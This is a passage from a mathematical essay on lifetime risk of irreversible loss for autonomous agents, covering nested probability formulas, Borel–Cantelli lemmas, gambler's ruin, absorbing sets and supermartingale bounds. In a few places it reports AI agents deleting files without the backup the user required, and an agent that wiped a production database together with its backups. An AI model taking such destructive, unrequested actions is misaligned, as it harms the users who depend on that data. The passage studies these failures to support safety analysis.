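| 0.95 | *fragile* | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.9995 | *damaged* | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.001% |

In every row, the lifetime risk stays within the 1% that p allows. With a higher q, milder trouble also counts as failure, so the agent uses up its 1% sooner. As a side effect, the lifetime risk is lower in the last two rows.

The number of permitted upgrades changes abruptly when q passes the value of a state, so a small error in that value can change the result. If the value of *fragile* is calculated as 0.9 to within 0.001, nobody can tell whether *fragile* meets a threshold of 0.9. For nested formulas, Tkachev and Abate propose calculating the outer probability twice, first with only the states that certainly pass the inner test and then with all those that might. For this server, the first calculation allows 100 upgrades and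 the second 1,005. A designer could avoid the problem by setting q at 0.89.

### How likely is a deep dip?

Suppose an excursion begins with probability r of returning home under the agent's own policy. This probability goes up and down during the excursion. Let D be the chance that it falls to q or below before the system returns home, where q is less than r.

Whenever such a dip occurs, the system still has at least a 1 − q chance of never returning. Excursions that dip and then fail to return therefore have a total probability of at least D × (1 − q). All failures to return together have probability 1 − r. So D × (1 − q) ≤ 1 − r, which means that

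D ≤ (1 − r) / (1 − q).

This is a case of Doob's inequality, which Tkachev and Abate use in a more general form. If a quantity is never negative and its expected next value never exceeds its present value, the chance that it ever reaches a level δ is at most its starting value divided by δ. Here the quantity is the probability of not returning, which starts at 1 − r, and the level is 1 − q.

For an excursion that starts with a 0.999 chance of return, the bound gives:

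| Dip to | Chance of the dip, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |

On the server, an excursion has exactly a 1% chance of reaching *fragile*, where the probability of return is 0.9. This equals the bound, so the bound can't be improved in general. The chance that the probability of return falls to 0.5 or below is 0.1%, half the bound, because the server has no state where it is between 0.9 and 0, and it can only fall that far if the server is lost.

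The same argument applies to a whole lifetime. Let L be the probability that, from some point on, the system never returns home, either because it is lost or because the agent never finishes the recovery. The share of runs that break the inner condition is then at least L and at most L / (1 − q). This upper bound is 2L for q = 0.5 and 10L for q = 0.9. An agent is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the formula if L is at most (1 − p)(1 − q). For p = 0.99 and q = 0.95 this limit is 0.0005, which the server agent reaches after 50 upgrades. The exact limit was 100 upgrades, so this shortcut is safe but permits only half as many as the formula does.

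### Fewer dips can mean more losses

The agent with the lowest risk of loss does not necessarily have the best chance of avoiding dips. Ohlmann and colleagues show this with an MDP in which an agent has to avoid certain bad states. The safest policy avoids them with probability 3/4, but it has only a 1/2 chance of never entering a state from which the probability of avoiding them is below 7/12. Another policy is no better at avoiding the bad states but has a 2/3 chance of staying out of these high-risk states. If both thresholds are 7/12, only the second policy satisfies the nested formula.

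They found the same conflict in a simulation of a robot on a slippery grid with dangerous edges. A wall divides the grid into a left and a right corridor, and the ground is most slippery near the left edge. The robot was to keep, for as long as possible, at least a 0.6 chance of staying off the edges until it reached its goal. It didn't have to reach the goal, so this requirement is not quite a formula about getting home. The best policy for meeting it took the right corridor. Compared with taking the left corridor, this policy had a lower chance of entering a high-risk state but a higher average risk of ending up at a dangerous edge.

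A designer who cares only about permanent loss should therefore limit it through p and keep q low. A high q makes sense if a large drop in recoverability is bad in itself, for instance because nobody has tested recovery from such a low level.

### One policy or one policy per operator

The results about nested formulas assume that the inner operator refers to the policy the agent is running. They change under the other convention, where each operator can have its own policy.

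Suppose the inner operator is instead evaluated under the best rescue policy, so that its probability of return is the recovery value. A lost state still has a value of 0, so the outer threshold still limits lifetime risk to 1 − p. But the formula no longer forces the agent to return home. An agent that waits forever in *damaged* satisfies it with p = 1 and q = 0.999, because a rescue would succeed with probability 0.999. The same agent fails with q = 1, so the two values of q are no longer equivalent.

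The bound on dips also fails for an agent that restores in place. An excursion in *damaged* has a recovery value of 0.999, so the bound would limit the chance of a dip to 0.5 or below to at most 0.2%. This agent is lost 0.5% of the time, because it isn't using the policy on which the 0.999 is based.

PRISM uses another convention for MDPs, under which a probability operator is true only if the bound holds for every policy. One policy in *damaged* is to wait forever, so the inner condition fails there for any q above 0. The whole formula is false for the server and for wait-or-work, no matter how careful the actual agent is, because some other agent could keep taking risks until it was lost. To test a particular agent, an engineer has to fix its policy first.

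The right figure for the inner operator depends on who would carry out the rescue. If operators can take over at any moment and are sure to do so when necessary, the recovery value is the right figure. If the agent will continue by itself, the figure has to come from the agent's own policy.

### The five readings compared

The last column below applies to an agent that works a fixed number of times and then waits forever, with λ = 0.001 and p = q = 0.99. The two nested formulas assume a single policy throughout.

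| Requirement | What it guarantees | Verdict on constant work | Uses of "work" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state not yet lost has recovery value at least q | Some policy could still bring a surviving system home; no limit on lifetime risk | Passes | Unlimited |
| Every permitted action keeps expected recovery value at least q | Risk of loss at most 1 − q at each step; no limit on lifetime risk | Passes | Unlimited |
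| Judged once from the start, expected recovery value is at least q at every future time | Lifetime risk at most 1 − q | Fails at step 11 | 10 |
| P≥1(G P≥q(F home)) | No lifetime risk, and certain return from every reachable state | Fails at the first use | 0 |
| P≥p(G P≥q(F home)) | Lifetime risk at most 1 − p; q sets how deep a dip counts as failure | Fails for every p above 0 | 10 |

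## When is eventual loss certain, and does independence matter?

An agent that works at every step in the wait-or-work system is certain to be lost eventually, because its hazard stays at 0.001 forever. Real hazards change as operators add backups and equipment wears out, and their exact size is unknown. One accident can also make another more likely. Under these conditions, whether eventual loss is certain depends mainly on whether the hazards add up to a finite total.

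### Hazards that shrink

Suppose that the hazards h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are known numbers below 1 that don't depend on what happens along the way. The system survives n steps only if it survives each in turn, so

P(not lost after n steps) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

This doesn't assume independence, because each hazard is already a probability given survival so far. As n grows, the product falls towards the probability of never being lost. That probability is above 0 exactly when the hazards are summable:

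1. If the sum is infinite, use the fact that 1 − h is at most e^(−h). The product is then at most e^(−(h₁ + … + hₙ)), which tends to 0.
2. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some step N add up to at most 1/2. The chance of loss after step N is no greater than their sum, so at least half of the systems that get through step N survive forever. The chance of getting that far is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is positive too.

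It is therefore not enough for the hazards to shrink to nothing. Compare a hazard of 1/(t+1)² at step t with one of 1/(t+1):

| Steps | Survival with hazard 1/(t+1)² | Survival with hazard 1/(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Limit | 50% | 0 |

In the last column the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which simplifies to 1/(n+1). In the middle column the product simplifies to (n+2)/(2(n+1)), which tends to 1/2.

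Loss can be certain and still be very far off. If the hazard at step t is 0.001/(t+1), the hazards sum to infinity and loss is certain, but the chance of loss doesn't reach 50% until after more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. For any finite period, the total hazard H over that period is more useful, because the chance of staying recoverable throughout is between 1 − H and e^(−H).

### Repeated accidents and a single loss

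The standard results on infinite sequences of random events are the two Borel–Cantelli lemmas:

- First lemma: if the probabilities of the events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen.
- Second lemma: if the probabilities have an infinite sum and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

Both lemmas suit accidents that can recur, such as a corrupted database. They are less useful for loss, which happens at most once. The probabilities of the events "the system becomes lost at step 1", "the system becomes lost at step 2" and so on add up to the lifetime risk, which is at most 1. The first lemma therefore applies even to an agent that always works, but it implies only that finitely many losses happen, which doesn't rule out a single loss. The second lemma doesn't apply, because these events exclude one another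 and so aren't independent.

(For an agent that always works, the probability of loss at exactly step k shrinks because fewer and fewer systems are left to lose, while the hazard stays at 0.001.)

The union bound caps lifetime risk, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the hazards along every possible run add up to at most δ, the lifetime risk is at most δ, even if each hazard depends on everything that happened before. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies this bound to a system that modifies itself. Before testing each proposed change, the system fixes a limit on the chance of accepting a change that is no improvement. If the limits add up to at most δ, the chance of ever accepting such a change is at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, but each limit must hold given everything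 that led up to its test.

The union bound ignores how events overlap, and the overlap can make a large difference. Suppose that, judged from the start, each of 1,000 steps has a 0.001 chance of an accident:

| How the accidents are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| One draw before the start decides whether every step has an accident or none does | 0.1% |
| Independent | 63% |
| Exactly one step has an accident, and each step is equally likely | 100% |

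The union bound gives 100% in all three cases, but hazards reflect the dependence between steps. If the first accident destroys the system, the hazard in the top row is 0.001 at step 1 and 0 afterward. In the bottom row it rises from 1/1,000 to 1/999, then 1/998, until it reaches 1 at the last step. A per-step threshold of 0.001 on the hazard would rule out the bottom case at step 2.

If the top case continues forever, the probabilities sum to infinity, yet 99.9% of runs never have an accident. The second lemma therefore needs some condition on dependence, but not full independence. Arthan and Oliva (2020) explain in *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* that, by a result of Erdős and Rényi, it is enough for every pair of events to be independent.

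### A version without independence

The mathematician Paul Lévy found a version of the lemmas that does not require independence. It uses the probability of each event given everything that happened before it. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events happen in a run exactly when these conditional probabilities add up to infinity in that run.

Ying and Degenne (2022) checked this result by computer in *A Formalization of Doob's Martingale Convergence Theorems in mathlib*. The proof tracks the number of events so far minus the sum of their conditional probabilities. The expected change in this difference is zero at every step, as with a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and the difference never moves by more than 1 per step. With probability 1, such a process doesn't tend to plus or minus infinity, so the count and the sum either both stay finite or both grow without limit.

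Since loss happens at most once, the hazards in almost every run have a finite sum. When a system is lost, the sum is finite because the hazards stop at the loss. In almost every run where the system survives forever, the hazards must also have a finite sum.

*Law of iterated logarithm for inner functions* (2026) contains a short proof that also gives a numerical bound. The paper states its lemma for information that shrinks from step to step, but the argument also works when the record of events grows, as it does here. The argument can be illustrated with a gambler who starts with $1 and at every step bets everything on the system surviving, at fair odds. If the hazard at a step is h, survival multiplies the money by 1/(1 − h), and loss takes all of it. The gambler's average fortune stays at $1, however the hazards depend on the past. But 1/(1 − h) is at least e^h, so once the system has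 survived a total hazard of H, the gambler has at least e^H dollars. Because the average is $1, this can happen in at most a fraction e^(−H) of runs.

The chance of surviving a total hazard of 5 is therefore at most 0.7%, whether the agent takes 5,000 steps with a hazard of 0.001 each or reaches the same total by taking larger risks after a run of good luck.

Some systems lose things gradually, such as a few customer records at a time. *Localization of reinforced random walks* (2011) gives a form of Lévy's lemma that applies to these systems if the damage in any one step has a fixed maximum. With probability 1, the total damage over a run is finite exactly when the sum of the expected damage at each step, given the history before that step, is finite.

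### When a lower limit makes loss certain

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that overlook a safety rule after a long conversation. In one test case, the user asks the agent to back up a file before deleting it. Many messages later, the user tells the agent to go ahead, and the agent may delete the file without backing it up.

Let hₖ be the probability that the agent breaks the rule at its k-th opportunity, given the full history up to then. Suppose there are fixed numbers ε₁, ε₂ and so on, with an infinite sum, such that hₖ is at least εₖ after every history in which the agent has kept the rule so far. The agent then breaks the rule eventually with probability 1. The proof is short:

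1. Let Aₖ be the event that the agent has kept the rule through opportunity k. After any history in Aₖ₋₁, it keeps the rule once more with probability 1 − hₖ, which is at most 1 − εₖ.
2. Averaging over those histories gives P(Aₖ) ≤ (1 − εₖ) × P(Aₖ₋₁).
3. Repeating this from the start gives P(Aₙ) ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₙ), which is at most e^(−(ε₁ + … + εₙ)).
4. The sum tends to infinity, so P(Aₙ) tends to 0.

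If the lower limit is the same ε every time, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here n is the number of times the agent could break the rule, not the number of messages in the conversation. Shen and colleagues count a violation as final even if the agent repairs the damage later, so the result applies directly to loss of recoverability.

The condition is demanding because the lower limit must hold after every safe history, forever. Shen and colleagues' benchmark estimates how often current agents overlook such rules, but no finite test can establish such a limit. They also describe ways the condition can fail. If the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every one is positive, yet the system survives forever with probability 0.29. The system might also reach a region where violations are impossible, or the operators might clear the conversation and restate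 the rule.

In wait-or-work, suppose an agent has at least a 1% chance of choosing "work" at every step, whatever its history. Its hazard is then at least 0.00001 at each step, so it is certain to be lost eventually. An agent that might settle into waiting forever doesn't meet this condition, even if it has worked thousands of times.

This is a different claim from the one about per-step thresholds, which are upper limits on each hazard. An upper limit alone neither prevents a large lifetime risk nor causes one. To show that loss is certain, one needs a lower limit:

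| What is true after every safe history | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|
| Each hazard is at most 0.001 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Each hazard is above 0 | Anything above 0, up to 1 |
| The hazards stay below limits that add up to δ | At most δ |
| Each hazard is at least 0.00001 | 1 |
| The hazards stay above limits with an infinite sum | 1 |

We can therefore predict certain loss only if we have reason to think that the agent will keep taking risks and that those risks won't shrink too fast. A positive chance of error at every attempt doesn't make an error inevitable, as Wu and colleagues also point out.

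### A constant hazard that nobody knows

Suppose "work" has the same risk λ every time, but nobody knows what λ is. An observer might describe this uncertainty with a Beta distribution, a standard family of probability curves for an unknown number between 0 and 1. The distribution Beta(1, 999) has an average of 0.001. It is also what an observer should believe after 998 safe uses, if every value of λ seemed equally plausible at first. (Littlewood and Wright used the same starting point to predict how reliably software would handle future demands, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).)

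After t more safe uses, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 999 + t), which has an average of 1/(1000 + t). For someone who doesn't know λ, this average is the hazard of the next use. Multiplying the survival chances gives 999/(999 + n) after n uses:

| Uses of "work" | Survival if λ is known to be 0.001 | Survival if λ follows Beta(1, 999) | Survival with a 10% chance that λ = 0, otherwise 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
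| 100 | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 50% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 9% | 10% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0 | 1% | 10% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The chance of surviving 1,000 uses is 50% instead of 37% because all the uses share the same unknown λ. Most survivors are cases where λ is low, since it then stays low for every use. If λ were drawn independently for each use from the same distribution, the chance of survival would be 37% again.

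The shared λ slows the loss but doesn't prevent it. The hazards 1/(1000 + t) shrink, but their sum is infinite, so Shen and colleagues' result applies. Lévy's version leads to the same conclusion because λ is above 0 with probability 1 under Beta(1, 999), and any constant positive hazard has an infinite sum.

The probability of surviving n uses is the average of (1 − λ)ⁿ over the possible values of λ. As n grows, (1 − λ)ⁿ tends to 0 for every positive λ but stays at 1 when λ = 0. The probability of survival therefore tends to m, the probability that λ is exactly 0, so eventual loss is certain only if m = 0.

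Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this fact to explain how regulators can certify aircraft software. If the software has no faults with probability m, and otherwise fails on each flight with probability p, the chance of n flights without a failure is

m + (1 − m)(1 − p)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't depend on n, so if m is 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even over the 100 million to a billion flights that Rushby and colleagues consider for a single aircraft type.

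Software can be free of faults, so a hazard of exactly 0 is possible. That is harder to believe for a whole server with physical backups, where even a tiny constant risk, such as fire, brings the long-run probability of survival back to 0. The value m measures an assessor's confidence, not chance from one step to the next. If a particular system has a positive λ and keeps operating, it is certain to be lost eventually.

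### Failures that come in clusters

Events during operation can also make steps depend on each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that cause failures often arrive together, a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, and operating conditions may become harsher, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather.

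They model this with a Markov chain, in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose that 0.1% of runs fail in the long run, and let Λ be the chance that a failure follows a failure. The higher Λ is, the more the failures bunch together, and the longer the quiet periods between them must be to keep the overall rate at 0.1%. If the first failure counts as loss, survival is as follows:

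| Λ | Survival after 1,000 runs | Survival after 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 37% | Practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.0045% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 37% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

For any Λ below 1, a run that follows a success still has a fixed positive chance of failing, so eventual loss is certain. At Λ = 1, every later run has the same outcome as the first, so a system that survives the first run is safe forever.

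Clustering also makes a long period without failures less reassuring. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to complete a long test without failing.

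### Why survivors seem to become safer

With the Beta(1, 999) distribution, the hazard is 0.001 for a new system, 0.0005 after 1,000 safe uses and 0.0001 after 9,000. The hazard falls because safe uses are evidence that λ is low, even though the system and its λ stay the same.

The same thing happens in a fleet of systems with different hazards. Suppose 500 systems have a hazard of 0.0019 and another 500 have a hazard of 0.0001, for an average of 0.001. After 1,000 steps, about 75 of the riskier systems and 452 of the safer ones are left. The survivors' average hazard is about 0.00035, although no system has become safer. Mi (1998), in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*, attributes the general effect to the growing share of low-risk members among those that remain.

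*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, reprinted from 1963) reports this pattern in the air conditioning of a fleet of jet airplanes. In the pooled records, the failure rate appeared to fall over time. Taken separately, each airplane had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed between airplanes.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, warn that mistaking a pattern in a population for a change in its members can lead to bad policy. Operators might see that old servers rarely fail and conclude that age protects them. If they then replaced the survivors with new servers from the original mix, the average hazard would rise back to 0.001.

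AI agents show a similar decline on long tasks. Ord found that a constant hazard fitted their results on software tasks fairly well in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Hamilton (2026) reanalysed data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, using a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is below 1 when the hazard falls over time. The parameter was below 1 for every model, and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

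Failing a task is usually not a permanent loss, but the arithmetic is the same. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard ten times further into a task is 40% of what it was. That decline is too slow for the hazards to have a finite sum, so the chance of success still tends to 0 as tasks get longer. The decline also does not show that agents become more reliable as they go. Hamilton notes that longer tasks in the data tend to be harder, and a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards would also produce a falling hazard.

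The data can't show whether some agents would never fail. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own logistic curve fitted about equally well, and both are defined so that the predicted success rate falls to 0 for very long tasks.

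## Can a system run forever and keep a real chance of never being lost?

It can, if its hazards shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Building up a reserve can do this, because losing the system then takes a longer and longer run of bad luck. The standard model of a reserve that grows and shrinks by chance is gambler's ruin.

### A reserve that can grow

Suppose a system has a reserve of k units. At each step it gains a unit with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p. When the reserve reaches 0, the system is lost.

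On a server, the units could be intact backup copies, if the agent keeps making new ones while accidents destroy old ones. They could also be spare machines that can replace a failed one, or hours in which operators can still intervene, such as the 48 hours that Railway now waits before carrying out a deletion.

Lancaster University's *Repeated trials and simple random walks* derives a gambler's chance of ruin from R, the chance that a gambler with £1 is eventually ruined. A gambler with £k can play one pound at a time, starting the next only when the last is gone. She is ruined only if she loses all k pounds. Each pound has the same chance R of being lost, independently of the others, so her chance of ruin is R^k.

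To find R, consider the first game of the gambler with £1. She loses it with probability 1 − p and is ruined. Otherwise she has £2, and her chance of ruin from there is R². So

R = (1 − p) + pR².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p. As with the recovery value, the smaller one is correct. If p is at most 1/2, the smaller solution is 1 and ruin is certain, however large the reserve. If p is above 1/2, ruin has probability

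((1 − p)/p)^k.

| Chance of gaining a unit, p | Ruin from k = 10 | Ruin from k = 20 | Ruin from k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.51 | 67% | 45% | 14% |
| 0.55 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.004% |
| 0.60 | 1.7% | 0.03% | Practically 0 |

A system with p = 0.55 and 20 units in reserve can therefore run forever with a 98% chance of never being lost. But the estimate of p has to be accurate, because the same reserve gives only a 55% chance if p is really 0.51.

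In the wait-or-work system, an agent that survives a use of "work" is back where it started and faces the same risk again. Here, with p = 0.55, a surviving system's reserve grows by at least 0.1 units per step on average, so later loss becomes less likely. The system can only be lost at the next step if it is down to its last unit, where the hazard is 0.45. Starting from ten units, it spends an average of only 0.3 steps at that level over its lifetime, so its total chance of being lost is 0.3 × 0.45, which gives the 13% in the table.

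This calculation assumes that the system loses one unit at a time. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database deleted all the backups with it, so those copies counted as a single unit.

It also assumes that the risks stay the same size as the reserve grows. Sigman (2009) gives the chance of building a reserve of k up to N before it runs out. With r = (1 − p)/p, it is

(1 − r^k) / (1 − r^N).

For p = 0.55, the chance of getting from 10 units to 20 is 88%. Suppose the operators then accept more risk and let the agent win or lose two units at a time. Having 20 units is now equivalent to having 10 before, so the chance of doubling the reserve again is still 88%. If they double the stakes after every doubling, the risk of loss stays at 12% each time instead of falling as the reserve grows. The system then survives five doublings with probability 53% and ten with probability 28%, and it is certain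 to be lost eventually.

### A reserve with a ceiling

Disks fill up, budgets run out, and operators can't delay deletions forever, so suppose the reserve can never exceed K units. When it is full, a gain changes nothing, but a loss still reduces it to K − 1.

Ruin is now certain for any p below 1, because K losses in a row are enough to empty the reserve from any level, and a system that runs forever will eventually have such a streak. With p = 0.55 and K = 10, the chance that any given ten steps are all losses is about one in 2,900.

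The expected time to ruin can still be very long. Let d_j be the expected number of steps the reserve takes to fall from j to j − 1.

1. At the ceiling, each step brings a loss with probability 1 − p, so d_K = 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.55 this is 2.22 steps.
2. Below the ceiling, the reserve may first go up to j + 1. It must then fall back to j before it can fall to j − 1. So d_j = 1 + p(d_{j+1} + d_j), which gives d_j = (1 + p × d_{j+1})/(1 − p).
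3. For p = 0.55, the times from the ceiling downward are 2.22, 4.94, 8.26 and so on. Each further level takes longer, because the reserve tends to climb back up.
4. Adding up all K of them gives the expected time from a full reserve to ruin: 55 × ((11/9)^K − 1) − 10K.

The same steps work for other values of p:

| Ceiling K | Expected steps, p = 0.45 | Expected steps, p = 0.50 | Expected steps, p = 0.55 |
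|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 110 | 254 |
| 20 | 156 | 420 | 2,790 |
| 50 | 455 | 2,550 | 1.25 million |

If a step is one day and p is 0.55, a full reserve of 10 lasts on average about eight months, a reserve of 20 nearly eight years, and a reserve of 50 more than 3,400 years. Once K is large, each extra unit multiplies the expected time by about 11/9. The expected time grows exponentially only when gains are more likely than losses. At p = 0.50 it is K(K + 1), and at p = 0.45 it grows roughly in proportion to K.

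Once a system with a ceiling of 50 has survived for a while, its hazard stops falling at roughly one in 1.25 million per step. Over a very long period, its risk is like that of an agent with a constant λ of 0.0000008. A larger reserve can make λ as small as the operators like, but λ stays above zero with any finite ceiling.

### What it takes to stay safe forever

The ceiling matters because of a general result about systems that run forever. A set of states is absorbing if a system inside it stays inside with probability 1. Tkachev and Abate prove that the chance of staying in a set A of safe states forever is zero from every starting state unless A contains an absorbing subset.

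The theorem has two conditions. The set A must be compact, which for a region of ordinary space means that it is bounded and includes its edges. The process must also be weakly continuous, which means roughly that a slight change in the present state only slightly changes what is likely to happen next. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let A_n be the states from which the system is certain to stay in A for the next n steps. These sets can only shrink as n grows.
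2. If none of them is ever empty, compactness implies that some states belong to all of them. From those states the system never leaves A, and together they form an absorbing set.
3. If A has no absorbing subset, then A_m must be empty for some m. No state is certain to stay in A for m steps, and the conditions imply that the chance of doing so is at most some fixed ρ below 1.
4. The chance of staying for m steps, n times in a row, is then at most ρⁿ, which tends to 0.

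Any finite set of states meets both conditions. For a finite chain, one can find the largest absorbing subset by crossing out every safe state that might lead outside, then every state that might lead to a crossed-out one, until nothing changes. For the gambler with a ceiling of 3, the first round crosses out 1, which might lead to 0. The next two rounds cross out 2 and then 3, which leaves no safe states, so ruin is certain.

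Without a ceiling, the rounds cross out 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Every state is eventually crossed out, so there is no absorbing subset here either. But infinitely many states remain after any finite number of rounds. For example, a gambler with £1,000 can't be ruined in the next 999 games. No single m therefore works for every state. The safe set {1, 2, 3, …} is not compact, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the gambler can have a positive chance of surviving forever.

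Tkachev and Abate's own example of this has an implicit reserve. At each step, a random factor multiplies a number x, and the system is safe as long as x stays between −1 and 1. The reserve is −log|x|, the distance from danger on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm of the factor's size is negative on average, the reserve tends to grow and x moves towards 0 without reaching it. The only absorbing state is 0. Removing it from the safe set leaves a set that has no absorbing subset and is no longer compact, but the chance of staying safe forever is still positive.

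*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends the theorem to systems that choose their actions. Such a system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1 under every policy, unless the safe set contains a subset in which at least one policy can keep the system forever with probability 1.

For a finite MDP, the corresponding notion is an end component, which is a set of states with a choice of actions in each. Those actions never lead out of the set and can take the system from any state in it to any other. The best chance of never being lost equals the best chance of reaching an end component that contains no lost state. In wait-or-work, the only such component is home with the action "wait". If the designers removed "wait", every policy would end in loss.

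The server with one backup has two such components: *normal* with "serve requests", and *damaged* with "wait". An agent can therefore install upgrades until one of them corrupts the database, then wait forever with no risk of being lost, but the system will never return to normal operation. If the operators want it to keep returning to normal operation, only the first component is left. The agent may take a limited number of risks first, but it must eventually stop taking them.

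### How much the noise matters

In continuous models, whether an absorbing subset exists depends largely on the disturbances. Suppose a controller keeps a room's temperature within a range despite random disturbances drawn from a normal distribution with constant spread. A normal distribution has no upper or lower limit, so at every step there is some chance that a disturbance will push the temperature out of the range. No bounded range therefore has an absorbing subset, and by Tkachev and Abate's theorem the temperature eventually leaves the range, however good the controller is.

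The result can be different if the disturbances are bounded. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems whose disturbances always lie in a known, bounded set. They call a region robustly invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it under any disturbances from that set. They prove that the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains such a region.

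This approach splits the problem into two parts. The first part looks for a robustly invariant region. One way is to find a function v that is negative outside the safe set and whose next value is always at least γ times its present value, where γ is a fixed number above 0 and at most 1. If v is 0 or more now, it stays that way under any allowed disturbance, so the states where v is at least 0 form such a region. The second part uses a finite sample of disturbances to bound the chance that the system reaches this region, where no risk remains, within a limited time and without first becoming unsafe.

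The method therefore gives a guarantee over unlimited time from limited data. It doesn't require the probability of each disturbance, but it does require exact knowledge of the system's dynamics and of the range of possible disturbances. One disturbance from outside that range could take the system out of the region.

### An arbitrarily small leak

Tkachev and Abate modify a process so that it makes a random jump with a small probability δ at each step. This jump reduces the probability of staying safe forever to zero, whether that probability was originally 1 or smaller.

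Adding the jump changes no one-step probability by more than δ, so a small enough δ makes the two models arbitrarily close. But if the jump lands outside the safe set with positive probability a, the changed process leaves the set with probability at least δa at every step, from every state in it. Its chance of staying safe for n steps is at most (1 − δa)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows.

A growing reserve doesn't help against such a leak. Take the gambler with p = 0.55, 20 units and no ceiling, and add a one-in-a-million chance per step that a single event wipes out the whole reserve:

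| Steps | Survival without the leak | Survival with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| 100,000 | 98.2% | 88.8% |
| 1 million | 98.2% | 36.1% |
| 10 million | 98.2% | 0.0045% |
| Forever | 98.2% | 0 |

For the first thousand steps, the two systems are almost indistinguishable. A fire, a stolen administrator password or a bug in the backup software could be a leak of this kind, because any of them can destroy every copy.

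This is a serious problem for the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues propose, which is proved in a world model. A verifier might correctly prove that an agent has a 98.2% chance of never being lost in the model. If the model leaves out a constant leak of δ per step, however small, the true chance is 0. The proof is still useful for a limited period, because if δ is one in a billion, a million steps add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

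Some errors do less damage. If p is 0.54 instead of 0.55, the risk of loss starting from 20 units rises from 1.8% to 4%, but survival forever remains likely. The guarantee fails if there is a constant risk of loss where the model assumes none, because the absorbing set depends on certain probabilities being exactly zero.

Measurement can't establish that a probability is exactly zero. Tkachev and Abate point out that if a model comes only from data, a negligible change to its probabilities removes every absorbing set. The data fit the changed model just as well. Claiming that an absorbing set exists therefore requires knowledge of how the system is built, such as a physical limit on what a disturbance can do.

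Approximate calculations are limited in a similar way. They can show that loss is certain, but not that it is avoidable. If the errors are small enough and the calculation rules out every safe state, the system will eventually leave those states. If some states survive round after round, the system may still be unable to stay in them, because the errors may hide a small chance of leaving.

### Bounding the risk with a supermartingale

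Within a given model, it isn't always necessary to calculate the lifetime risk exactly. It can be enough to find a function g that assigns each state a number, never below 0, and whose expected next value is never more than its present value. Such a quantity is a supermartingale, and the function is a supermartingale certificate. Doob's inequality, which also bounded the chance of deep dips in the return probability, then gives

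P(g ever reaches c) ≤ g(start) / c.

Work on monitoring usually calls this Ville's inequality. If every lost state has a value of at least c, it limits the lifetime risk.

For the gambler without a ceiling, a suitable function is g(k) = r^k, where r = (1 − p)/p. Its expected next value is

p × r^(k+1) + (1 − p) × r^(k−1) = r^k × ((1 − p) + p) = r^k.

So g stays the same on average. At ruin it equals r⁰ = 1, so by the inequality with c = 1, the chance of ruin is at most r^k. This bound equals the exact chance found earlier, but we get it by checking one step instead of following the whole game. The same function shows that with p = 0.55, the chance that a reserve of 20 ever falls to 10 is at most r²⁰/r¹⁰, or about 13%.

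The check fails if there is a ceiling K. At K, a gain no longer lowers g, so the expected next value of g is 2p times its present value, a 10% rise for p = 0.55. The condition holds at every other level, but one failure is enough to invalidate the certificate. No other function could provide a valid certificate, because ruin is certain with a ceiling.

A modified certificate still works for a limited period. If g rises by at most β per step on average, the chance of reaching c within n steps is at most (g(start) + nβ)/c. With a full reserve of 50, g starts at 0.000044 and β is a tenth of that, which gives a bound of 4.4% over 10,000 steps. The actual risk is about 0.8%, well below the bound.

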